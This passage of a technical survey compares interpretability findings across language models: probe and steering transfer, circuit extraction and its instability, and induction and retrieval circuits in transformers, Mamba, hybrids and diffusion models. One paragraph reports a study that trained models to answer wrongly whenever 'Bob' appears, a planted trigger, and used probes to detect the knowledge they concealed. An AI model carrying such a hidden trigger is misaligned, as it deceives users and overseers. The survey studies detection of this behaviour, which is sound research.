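A steering vector is a change in the hidden state, so when the map Mh_A + b carries it from model A to model B, the constant b cancels out and the vector δ becomes Mδ. A probe gives an activation in model A the score w·h_A. To use the probe on model B, researchers first need to translate B's activations into A's coordinates with a separately fitted reverse map, N. The score is then w·(N h_B) = (Nᵀw)·h_B, so the transferred probe is Nᵀw.

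Sadeghi and Becker measured a probe's accuracy as the chance that it scores a random example with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. If the receiving model's own probe scores 0.96 and a transferred one scores 0.90, the transferred probe keeps 0.40 of 0.46, or 87%, of the performance above chance. For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81–91% of this performance in all twelve combinations of concept and model pair. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 combinations.

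The difference is only a tendency, since nine of the twelve combinations were inconclusive under criteria the researchers had set in advance. The probes were also almost perfect at the start, which makes their losses look small. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65–79% and did better than the steering vectors in nine combinations. The maps also fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the loss in steering.

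Even within one model, the best direction for detecting truthfulness was not the best for steering. Steering along it had only 21–64% of the effect of steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, when both disturbed unrelated text equally. A direction can be good for detection because it avoids irrelevant variation in the activations, but this does not make it the best direction for changing the output.

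### Why a shared feature is not a shared algorithm

A feature is like a variable in a program, and two programs can compute the same variable in different ways. For example, one parity algorithm counts the ones in the input, while another flips a stored bit each time it reads a one. Both end up representing whether the number of ones is odd, so a probe for this feature could transfer perfectly between networks that use different algorithms.

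Steering tests a feature's effects only in the layers after the one where researchers add the vector. Two models may detect dogs in different ways even if the same vector makes both more likely to output "dog". A related problem appeared in McCann's small transformers, which relied on their components to different degrees even though their outputs were nearly the same and a rotation aligned their activations.

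Networks can also use similar representations differently. Murphy and Brostow found that vision models trained without labels resembled language models in their activations, but not in how changes to those activations affected their outputs. This difference remained after the researchers added simple classifiers to read out the categories. Conversely, Koepke and colleagues cite work in which networks agreed in function although their internal representations did not align.

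The same applies to agents' goals. A second maze-solving agent could have channels that match the first agent's cheese channels, yet go to the cheese much more often or only in different situations.

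## Comparing circuits across transformer language models

A circuit describes more of an algorithm than a feature does, because it includes the connections through which a network's parts pass information. In 2026, several teams compared circuits across language models and mostly reported that models with the same ability implement it differently. However, some of this variation also appears when researchers extract a circuit from the same model twice.

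### Extracting and scoring a circuit

To extract a circuit, researchers usually treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. The residual stream allows an edge from any node to any later one. The circuit is a small set of these edges that preserves most of the model's performance on a task.

Most discovery methods need pairs of prompts: a clean one, and a corrupted one that removes or changes the information behind the answer. ACDC, an automated form of activation patching, tests the edges one at a time. It replaces what an edge carries with what it would carry on the corrupted prompt, and deletes the edge if the model's output probabilities barely change. Attribution methods are faster because they estimate the effect of every edge at once. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, give the basic estimate for an edge from component u to component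 v:

score(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

Here x_u and x′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the gradient measures how strongly the task score L responds to changes in v's input. EAP-IG, a popular refinement, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, score the resulting circuits in four ways:

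- Faithfulness is how closely the model's output probabilities match the original ones when every edge outside the circuit carries corrupted activations.
- Sufficiency is the model's accuracy under the same conditions.
- Necessity is tested by corrupting the circuit's own edges and leaving the rest intact, which should bring accuracy close to zero.
- Minimality is the share of the model's edges that the circuit contains.

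These scores depend on what researchers substitute for the removed activations, such as zeros, averages or values from other prompts. Seth and colleagues point out that this choice can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

Circuits from the same model are easy to compare with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either. If each circuit has 100 edges and they share 60, the index is 60/140, or 0.43. This does not work for models of different sizes. Pythia-70m's graph has 1,324 edges and Pythia-410m's has 80,581, and nothing shows which edges correspond. Researchers therefore compare more abstract properties, such as what attention heads do, the depth at which a signal appears, or which concepts have their own neurons. As with Trott's axes of correspondence, two models can match in one of these respects but not in another.

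### How much circuits vary within one model

Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers varied how common the words were in Pythia's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, and ran ACDC on three fresh samples of prompts for each condition.

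Most of the difference between the circuits for rare and common words also appeared between repeated extractions within a single frequency band. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for circuits from different samples of the same band. Across the five models, changing the band lowered the overlap by only 0.013 to 0.032.

These differences also had little effect on what the circuits could do. The researchers took the edges common to all five conditions and added those that appeared for only one band. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the common edges and the full circuit. A stricter core, containing only the edges common to all five conditions,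 kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest.

Redundancy can explain this pattern. If either of two edges is enough to deliver a piece of information, ACDC can delete one but must then keep the other. Small differences between prompts can determine which one it keeps, so the resulting circuits can contain different edges even though the model did the same thing in both cases.

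To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying from the prompt or ignoring it and using a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated extractions of the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement in Pythia gave the same result as copying, with circuits that differed between frequency bands but worked across them.

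The discovery method affected the circuits more than word frequency did. In the Pythia models, EAP-IG and ACDC circuits of the same size overlapped by 0.28 to 0.60. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared EAP-IG with another attribution method on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The two methods' circuits for the same task in the same model overlapped by 0.23 on average, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Anyone who used one method on Llama and another on Gemma could easily mistake the effect of the method for a difference between the models' mechanisms.

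How similar circuits appear also depends on the size of the components being compared. When Li and Subramani built circuits from heads and whole MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of the components in a single example's circuit recurred in at least half of the task's examples, compared with 3.9% for individual neurons. But the coarser circuits were not specific to their tasks. In circuits found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Two models could therefore appear to share a mechanism because the method found general-purpose components in both.

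Coarse evaluation can also make a circuit look more complete than it is. Many researchers keep all the edges leaving any component in a circuit, not just those the method selected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the edges common to all conditions, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.

### Numerical comparison in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, studied how models judge which of two numbers is larger. They used four Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, Llama3-8b-instruct and Gemma2-9b-instruct. All six answered at least 98% of questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" correctly. To make the corrupted prompts, the team swapped the two numbers. They then patched clean activations into the corrupted run and measured how far this restored the clean answer:

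recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the model's output score for the answer. A component gets 0 if it makes no difference and 1 if it fully restores the answer's score.

In Qwen2.5-3b, two heads in layer 24 scored 0.37 and 0.20, and no other head exceeded 0.08. The same two heads also scored highest when the numbers had two or eight digits instead of four. In a plot of the model's activations along the two directions in which they varied most, "yes" and "no" prompts were separate after layer 24 but not before it, which suggests that these heads create the signal instead of passing it on. A head in layer 20 feeds both of them. One of the two contributes most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other to a neuron that promotes "No".

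The other Qwen models also had one or two heads in a middle or late layer that seemed to create the signal. In Llama and Gemma, the signal was already visible before the layer with the highest-scoring head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen family has a consistent, localised circuit, while Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many components.

Their scores support this conclusion for Gemma, whose top three heads scored 0.08, 0.07 and 0.07. The support is weaker for Llama, whose top two heads scored 0.23 and 0.09, a sharper contrast than the 0.22 and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-7b. The Qwen circuits also vary more than the conclusion suggests. The strongest connection between heads scored 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7b and 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3b, but only 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7b and 0.02 in Qwen3-4b. The Qwen models clearly share late heads that write the answer signal, but may not share the rest of the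 circuit.

The earlier appearance of the signal in Llama and Gemma is better evidence of a difference between families, but the plots covered only two directions, so a weaker signal could have existed earlier in Qwen. Llama and Gemma were also the largest models and the only ones labelled as instruction-tuned, so size or instruction tuning could also explain the difference.

The focus on attention heads may have affected the result for Gemma, because a search for important heads could miss a mechanism that depends mostly on MLPs. In the two small Gemma 2 models that Li and Subramani tested, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits. *Beyond Patching* (2026) found a related contrast between two much smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, numerical comparison was concentrated in two heads, but Pythia-160M used five heads and late MLP blocks that also contributed to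 subject-verb agreement.

### One ability, different important heads

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on four tasks. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about a billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. One task was indirect-object identification, in which a model given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary".

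Earlier researchers had described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small with several types of head. Name-mover heads attend to the indirect object, Mary. S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated subject, John, and make that name less likely. Xu searched each model for heads with these attention patterns and for previous-token and induction heads, then replaced each group's outputs with their averages. The table shows each model's original accuracy and the resulting change in percentage points.

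| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model depended most on a different type of head. As a control, Xu removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, ten times. Removing OLMoE's name-movers lowered performance by 18 points, compared with an average of 0.5 for random heads, and removing OLMo's S-inhibition heads lowered it by 32 points, compared with 6.6. Xu used the same prompts and procedure for all three models, so the instability of ACDC's edge lists cannot explain these differences.

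Redundancy can still hide a group of heads' contribution to a task, because the model may perform well without them. In Pythia, removing the name-movers alone slightly improved accuracy. Removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 53 points, 20 more than removing the S-inhibition heads alone did, and made the model score "John" above the correct name on average.

Measuring accuracy also exaggerates the contrast between the models. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads hardly changed its accuracy, but it cut the average lead of the correct name over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 logits. By this second measure, S-inhibition heads matter in all three models. OLMoE's accuracy was low even before the heads were removed because it often ranked some other word above both names, though it ranked the correct name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts.

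Xu's other tasks were judging that one year comes after another, continuing sequences such as the days of the week, and remembering which person lives in which city. Xu reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same most important type of head with a comparable effect. This claim depends on how close two effects must be to count as comparable. In the city task, for example, previous-token heads were the most important type in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them lowered performance by 32 and 38 points respectively.

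Previous-token heads ranked first in OLMoE on three of the four tasks, so Xu hypothesises that mixture-of-experts models rely on them for many abilities, but says this needs testing on other such models. The evidence from the task about years is weak. Removing previous-token heads lowered OLMoE's accuracy by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for task-specific heads, but removing the task-specific heads changed the margin between right and wrong answers slightly more.

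Xu also had only one training run of each model, so some of the differences between Pythia and OLMo could be differences between seeds. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, point out that researchers rarely test whether circuits are stable across different instances of the same architecture.

### The same concepts at different depths in code models

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) starts from a list of programming concepts instead of a list of head types. The programming language's grammar fixes this list in advance, so the same measurement applies to any model. The paper compares Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust.

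For a concept such as the "for" loop, Wilam wrote varied prompts that all contained one and recorded the MLP neurons that were active on every prompt. Call this set A. Set B came from prompts in which the word "for" appeared only in places such as comments, strings and variable names. The concept fraction is the share of A that does not also belong to B:

concept fraction = |A \ B| / |A|

If 200 neurons respond to "for" loops and 150 of them also respond to the bare word, the fraction that respond to the loops but not the word is 0.25. The "circuits" here are sets of neurons that respond to a concept, not pathways that Wilam traced through the network.

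Broadly the same concepts had the most dedicated neurons in both models. The correlation between the models' rankings was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, so one ranking accounts for less than half of the variation in the other. In Qwen, simple Python keywords such as "import" and "break" had an average fraction of 0.314, compared with 0.090 for constructs such as loops and function definitions. In DeepSeek, the two averages were almost equal, at 0.144 and 0.151. Some of the similarity between the rankings may come from using the same prompts for both models, since Wilam finds that a concept's fraction depends strongly on how ambiguous its keyword is.

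The concepts' locations differed much more. Concept fractions peaked at around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, and at layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. Each model used roughly the same depth for both languages. The sets also grew differently from layer to layer. For six simple Python keywords, Qwen had a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12.

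Wilam concludes that models share what they represent but not where or how they process it. The results on location and growth depend on a fixed threshold, which counts a neuron as active if its absolute activation exceeds 0.5 in either model. If activations typically differ in size between the two models, or grow at different rates through the layers, this threshold could shift the apparent location of a concept. Wilam also tried two lower thresholds but found no useful structure with them.

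The causal evidence covers only Python in Qwen. Of the seven concepts for which Wilam reports detailed ablation results, four clearly passed the test, two were marginal and one failed. With only two models, the comparison can show that depth may vary, but not how common this is or whether a third model would rank the concepts similarly.

### Which descriptions survive a change of family

None of the comparisons between model families shows how much of the variation in circuits comes from the models themselves. Measuring that would require several training runs of each model, repeated extractions and more than one discovery method. The Pythia results do show which kinds of evidence are most vulnerable to these other sources of variation.

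Differences between lists of edges are the weakest evidence that two models work differently. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families were 52% to 82% similar in structure. Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two extractions from the same model would be. Differences in the effects of removing heads, like those Xu found, are more convincing, provided researchers also check for backup components.

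The most informative test within a model is to run a circuit on inputs from another condition. Researchers cannot do the same between models, because Pythia's edges cannot be run inside OLMo. They would instead have to use causal abstraction to test one proposed algorithm against both models.

Broad roles seem to generalise best across model families. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found attention heads for splitting, transmission and fact retrieval in two Qwen3 models, a Llama model and a Mistral model. Ablation confirmed these roles more clearly in some families than in others. But the categories are loose enough to include more than 300 heads in both Llama and Mistral, so finding all three in a model is a weak test of generalisation.

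More detailed descriptions generalise less well. Xu found heads with similar attention patterns in all three models, but the heads' importance varied widely. The ranking of concepts in Wilam's code models carried over only moderately, and the concepts' depth did not carry over at all. Researchers can therefore use a circuit from one model family as a list of candidate components for another, but they need to test again which components matter and where they are.

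Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are both ordinary dense transformers of similar size, so a fundamental difference in architecture cannot explain why they differ in their reliance on previous-token heads. The cause could be smaller design choices, the training data or the random seed, and comparing two finished models cannot separate these possibilities.

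## Comparing transformers with state-space and recurrent models

All the language models in the circuit comparisons were transformers, so they could all use attention to retrieve earlier text. State-space and recurrent models have to retrieve it differently. A finding about transformers can carry over to them in three senses: the research tool may still work, the model may use the same algorithm, or a similar component may run that algorithm in a similar part of the network. A tool can still work on a model that uses a different algorithm, and two models can run the same algorithm in different components.

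### Looking up earlier tokens and carrying them forward

Suppose a text contains the tokens A and B, then some other tokens, then A again, and the model should predict B. An attention layer stores two vectors for every token it has read: a key, which later tokens can match against, and a value, which they can copy. At the second A, the layer computes a query q and outputs

output = Σ wₛ vₛ, with wₛ proportional to exp(q · kₛ)

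Here kₛ and vₛ are the key and value at position s, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. To predict B, the model needs a large weight at B's position, but the query comes from A. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head has already marked B as coming after A, so B's key matches the query. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this K-composition, because the earlier head's output becomes part of the later head's key.

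A state-space model keeps no such list. It has a state of fixed size, and when the second A arrives, that state must already contain whatever the model needs from the distant past. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, give the update for Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba. In the notation used here, it is

mₜ = aₜ mₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜᵀ

The state m is a grid of numbers. The last term stores the value vₜ under the key kₜ, and the decay factor aₜ makes older entries fade. Reading the state with a query q gives

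output = Σ dₛ (q · kₛ) vₛ

where dₛ is the product of the decay factors since position s. Both architectures therefore compute a weighted sum over earlier tokens, but attention can be much more selective. If the right position matches the query with a score of 5 and a wrong one with a score of 3, attention gives the right one e², or about 7.4, times as much weight. The state-space layer gives it only 1.7 times as much, before any decay. Its capacity is also limited. If keys have 64 entries, at most 64 of them can be perpendicular to one another, so with more stored pairs the values start to mix.

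A state-space model also cannot store B under A when it reads A, because B hasn't arrived yet. It has to store the pair when it reads B, which requires information about the preceding token. Mamba has a short convolution before the state update that normally mixes each token with the three before it. A single Mamba layer can therefore form the pair and store it, while a standard transformer needs two layers of attention.

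### Transformer tools on recurrent models

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three interpretability methods developed for transformers on two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV, and found that all three mostly worked.

Steering vectors changed the models' behaviour, though often less than in transformers. In Mamba, steering changed the probability of a tested behaviour by at most about 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Steering had little effect in either model on refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The tuned lens uses a small trained map to read a provisional next-token prediction from each layer. These predictions improved steadily with depth, as in transformers.

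The third method was probing for knowledge that a model does not express. The team fine-tuned models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. On hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt, probes trained on easy questions with "Alice" still ranked a true answer above a false one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These methods transferred easily because they work on the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have. Steering also worked when Paulo and colleagues added the vectors to the recurrent state, which transformers lack. Steering both the state and the residual stream had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the stream already changes the state.

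Circuit analysis needed more adaptation, since Mamba has no attention heads to serve as nodes. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) instead used whole layers and their internal parts as nodes. They gave a 48-layer Mamba a version of the indirect-object task in which two of three friends give something to the third, and the model must supply the third friend's name. ACDC and edge attribution, two methods for finding circuits in transformers, both produced sparse circuits.

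Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also looked for the smallest sets of layers that had to move task information between tokens for the model to succeed. Layers 15 and 39 appeared in every set they found. They could use averaged activations to overwrite one name with another in layer 39, which changed the model's answer to match. The tools transferred from transformers, but the circuit's parts had no obvious counterparts among GPT-2's name-mover and S-inhibition heads.

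### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared the features of Pythia-160M, a transformer, with those of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. The two models had the same tokeniser and training dataset, so architecture was the main difference between them. The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with it.

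The average of these best correlations was 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95. To interpret these figures, Wang and colleagues ran three further comparisons:

| Compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features from a second autoencoder on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Features from a Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| Features from Mamba | 0.74 |

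The third comparison matched individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba and found almost no similarity. Changing the architecture added only 0.02 to the shortfall from a perfect match, so most of the shortfall came from training autoencoders and language models more than once. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the match in Mamba was about as good as the match in the other Pythia model. Results for RWKV were similar, though slightly lower.

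The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Models with the same tokeniser receive this information directly, so these matches are unsurprising. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, but they also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so their lower correlations alone do not show an effect of architecture. Features with correlations below 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning.

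Mamba may also have had a small advantage in this test. It has twice as many layers as Pythia, so its autoencoders supplied about 590,000 candidate features, compared with 295,000 from the second Pythia model. A larger pool makes a high best match more likely. The result is still good evidence that the two architectures learn many of the same features. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, it covers only features that sparse autoencoders can find, and rarer features may differ more.

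The features' locations also transferred in a limited sense, because they appeared in roughly the same order in both models. A feature in one of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its match at about the same relative depth in Mamba, which has 24 layers, so a feature in Pythia's layer 6 would usually match one around Mamba's layer 12.

### Induction in Mamba and the off-by-one difference

Wang and colleagues next looked for an induction circuit in the same Mamba model, using random sequences of the form A B ... A. They made a second version of each sequence with B replaced, and used path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change spread only along chosen routes. They first replaced each layer's state just before the second A. Replacing layer 17's state lowered B's logit by 8 to 10 points, whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Replacing layer 20's lowered it by 0.7 to 2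 points, and most other layers had little effect.

The team then traced how the information enters layer 17's state. Only one position mattered: the token immediately after B. Patching the state's input there lowered B's logit by 9 to 17 points, while patching it at A or B did almost nothing. One step further back, the convolution's inputs from both A and B mattered. The account for a sequence A B X ... A is therefore:

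1. When the model reads X, layer 17's convolution combines information from A and B.
2. The layer writes this combined information into its state.
3. The state carries it forward until the second A.
4. The second A retrieves B from the state.

Wang and colleagues call this delay "off-by-one" because Mamba stores the pair one token later than a transformer, which stores it at B. They don't know why the delay happens. The convolution already covers both tokens when the model reads B, so the architecture doesn't require the extra step.

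The finding holds in more than one model and task. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had already found that layer 39 of their larger Mamba also uses the convolution to shift names one position forward. Wang and colleagues found the same delay when their smaller Mamba identified indirect objects.

Researchers have concluded that Mamba and transformers use the same induction algorithm, since both store a link between neighbouring tokens and look it up later, but they had not measured this similarity quantitatively. The components clearly differ. In Mamba, a convolution replaces the previous-token head, and the recurrent state performs the lookup that the induction head performs in a transformer.

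### The same accuracy from different arrangements

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison. They trained small networks with seven architectures on associative recall, in which a network reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" and then a key, "C", and must answer "3". After corrupting the relevant key, they restored the original activations at a single position just before the second layer. If restoring them at the value ("3") recovers the answer, the first layer has stored the pair there. If restoring them at the final "C" recovers it, the first layer has already completed the retrieval.

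The table shows the probability of the correct answer in the largest networks of four designs. Based combines short convolutions with linear attention, a form of attention that takes less compute and, like Mamba, keeps a fixed-size state. DeltaNet also uses linear attention.

| Design | Uncorrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 4% |
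| Based | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet | 85% | 1% | 85% |

By this test, Mamba does not use induction, because a single layer performs the whole task. But Arora and colleagues found that, within that layer, the convolution first moved information about the key to a later position, and the state-space part then retrieved it. In nine of the ten successful Mamba networks, this position was one token past the value, the same delay that Wang and colleagues found. Arora and colleagues therefore concluded that Mamba does perform induction. Whether it shares the transformer's algorithm depends on whether the definition of induction requires two stages or two layers.

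Mamba failed at associative recall without its convolution, or with one too short to include the previous token. In a second task, where the distance between keys and values could vary, Mamba scored 93% without the convolution. It stored each pair at the value and used two layers, much as a transformer does. Removing the convolution, a small change to the architecture, thus changed the arrangement Mamba learned, even though it still solved the task. Like the modular-addition results, this is evidence against the general claim that learned algorithms don't depend on architecture, though it also shows that Mamba can learn the transformer's arrangement under some conditions.

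### Retrieval in larger models

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) found more similarity in pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test in which the model answers with the letter of an option. In Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, a "gather" head condenses each option into its last token. At the end of the prompt, an "aggregate" head reads these summaries and picks out the relevant one. In a pruned version of Llama, disabling a single gather or aggregate head lowered accuracy from 66% to about 25%, the level of guessing.

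Two Mamba models used the same two steps. Bick and colleagues pruned each model and removed all but a few heads from its last two remaining layers. They then restricted those heads to the connections that the proposed mechanism needs, and accuracy did not fall. (The "heads" in Mamba are separate channels of its recurrence, which researchers can write in the same form as attention.)

The Mamba versions were less precise. Their weights spread to neighbouring tokens, and the task was split among more heads. The pruned Llama reached 98% of its score with one aggregate head. Llamba-8B, based on Mamba-2, needed two to reach 95%, and Falcon-Mamba-7B, based on the original Mamba, needed four to reach 86%.

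Llamba is weak evidence for convergence because its developers trained it to imitate Llama. Its gather and aggregate heads even appear in the same layers as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba is better evidence. Its heads are in layers 35 and 36 of 64, close to the relative depth of Llama's, which are in layers 16 and 17 of 32.

Bick and colleagues also tested whether this one component explains why state-space models retrieve less well. A version of Llamba whose layers had each learned separately to imitate one of Llama's layers scored 33% on MMLU. Replacing a single layer with Llama's original usually changed the score little or lowered it, but replacing layer 17, which contains the strongest aggregate heads, raised it to 50%.

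These results seem to conflict with the table above, in which Mamba needed only one layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to the shallow networks and artificial tasks in an earlier report of the experiments in the table. A more specific explanation, based on the convolution results, is that Mamba can link adjacent tokens within a layer, but an answer option and its letter are often several tokens apart.

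### Models that mix attention with recurrence

Hybrid models use a few attention layers among many recurrent ones. In Zamba2-7B, Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads and left all the state-space layers intact. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 64% to 35%, while performance on knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tested the stronger hypothesis that the state-space layers contribute nothing to retrieval. Kale and colleagues report that in those experiments, disabling the attention heads removed retrieval and the recurrent layers did not compensate.

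Later experiments showed that the recurrent layers do contribute. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrid models a list of eight word pairs and a question about one of them. One of these models, Qwen3.5-9B, has three linear-attention layers before each ordinary attention layer. The researchers took the output of one such group at the last token of a prompt asking about "banana" and inserted it into a prompt asking about "ginger". The model then gave the word paired with "banana" in 99% of cases. The linear-attention layers build the query, and the next attention layer uses it to look up the answer.

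Removing the same three layers left accuracy at 100%, so accuracy alone would have hidden their role. The next attention layer's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers compensated. Hybrids therefore have the same problem with backup components as ordinary transformers.

Zeng and colleagues then moved the query-building layers between architectures. Granite 4.0 uses Mamba-2 layers instead of Qwen's linear attention, and a different company trained it. The team fitted linear maps to translate between the models' activations but changed neither model's weights. Accuracy in the receiving model was as follows:

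| Layers moved | Own layers removed | Replaced by a linear map | Replaced by the other model's layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite 1B | 1% | 24% | 92% |
| Granite 1B to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B to Granite 7B | 0% | 14% | 94% |
| Granite 7B to Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 30% | 46% |

For the last row, the team cut Qwen off after its main lookup layer, which lowered its normal accuracy to 75%. Granite 7B uses two groups of layers for the lookup, while Qwen3.5-9B relies mainly on one, which may explain why that transfer worked poorly.

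The first three transfers are among the strongest evidence that different architectures can learn the same algorithm, because one model's layers worked in place of another's. Most comparisons find only similar parts in two models. The poor results with linear maps show that the translation alone could not perform the task. However, the layers had to perform only one narrow task, and both models already had attention layers that could use the query.

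Kale and colleagues studied questions that require two lookups. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first find Alice and then the garden. They copied the final token's activations from one story into another in which Alice was somewhere else. If the activations carry the answer, the model should give Alice's location from the first story. If they carry only "Alice", it should give her location in the second.

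In all twelve models tested, including ordinary transformers, the main change from "Alice" to a location happened in a layer with attention. In Nemotron-H, a hybrid model, attention accounted for 95% of this change, although only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention. The recurrent layers carried "Alice" to the attention layer that used it.

Recurrent layers can also retrieve facts themselves. Kale and colleagues swapped two people's locations in the memory of the recurrent layers that follow the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the swapped location by 1.3 to 2.7, though the effect was usually too small to change the model's first choice. One of the four, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, is a pruned and distilled version of a 12-billion-parameter model that showed no such effect. The general type of architecture therefore does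 not determine which components retrieve a fact.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Granite 7B is a mixture-of-experts model and Qwen3.5-9B is not, so the transfer from Qwen also succeeded despite that difference. Experts replace only the MLP blocks, so researchers can trace retrieval much as before, but explaining what an MLP block does would also require explaining which experts the router selects.

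Zeng and colleagues also compared six sizes of Qwen3.5. In models with up to 9 billion parameters, one group of linear-attention layers built the query for all the main lookup layers. In the two largest models, a 27-billion-parameter dense model and a 35-billion-parameter mixture of experts, several groups built the query. Removing these groups left the dense model's accuracy at 100% but reduced the mixture of experts' accuracy to 34%.

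The mixture-of-experts model may have fewer backup routes. This could be because of its experts, or because it has fewer layers that move information between tokens (40, compared with 64 in the dense model).

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with masked positions and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides, rather than writing from left to right. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, adapted sparse autoencoders to two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They had to decide whether to train the autoencoders on masked or unmasked positions, a choice that does not arise in ordinary language models. They also had to redefine steering as adding a feature's direction in every round.

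With these changes, the autoencoders found readable features, and steering often worked better than in comparable ordinary models. On a score that combines the intended change with fluency, the best result was 0.38 in Dream's deepest tested layer and −0.02 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The repeated intervention may explain part of this advantage. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that Dream's developers built it by further training an ordinary language model. Dream may have inherited its features from that model, so they are weak evidence that diffusion training produces the same features by itself.

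In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) avoided this problem by training small diffusion models and ordinary transformers from scratch, with architectures that differed only in the direction of attention. Both kinds learned induction only if they had at least two layers. In the diffusion models, the circuit had an extra branch. One head in the first layer recorded the token before the mask, and another recorded the token after it. Heads in the second layer then used both to find the matching passage, whether it came earlier or later in the text.

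The two branches could work separately. Catruna and Radoi wrote prompts in which the token before the mask pointed to one answer and the token after it pointed to another. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Disabling either first-layer head shifted the prediction towards the answer that the other head supported.

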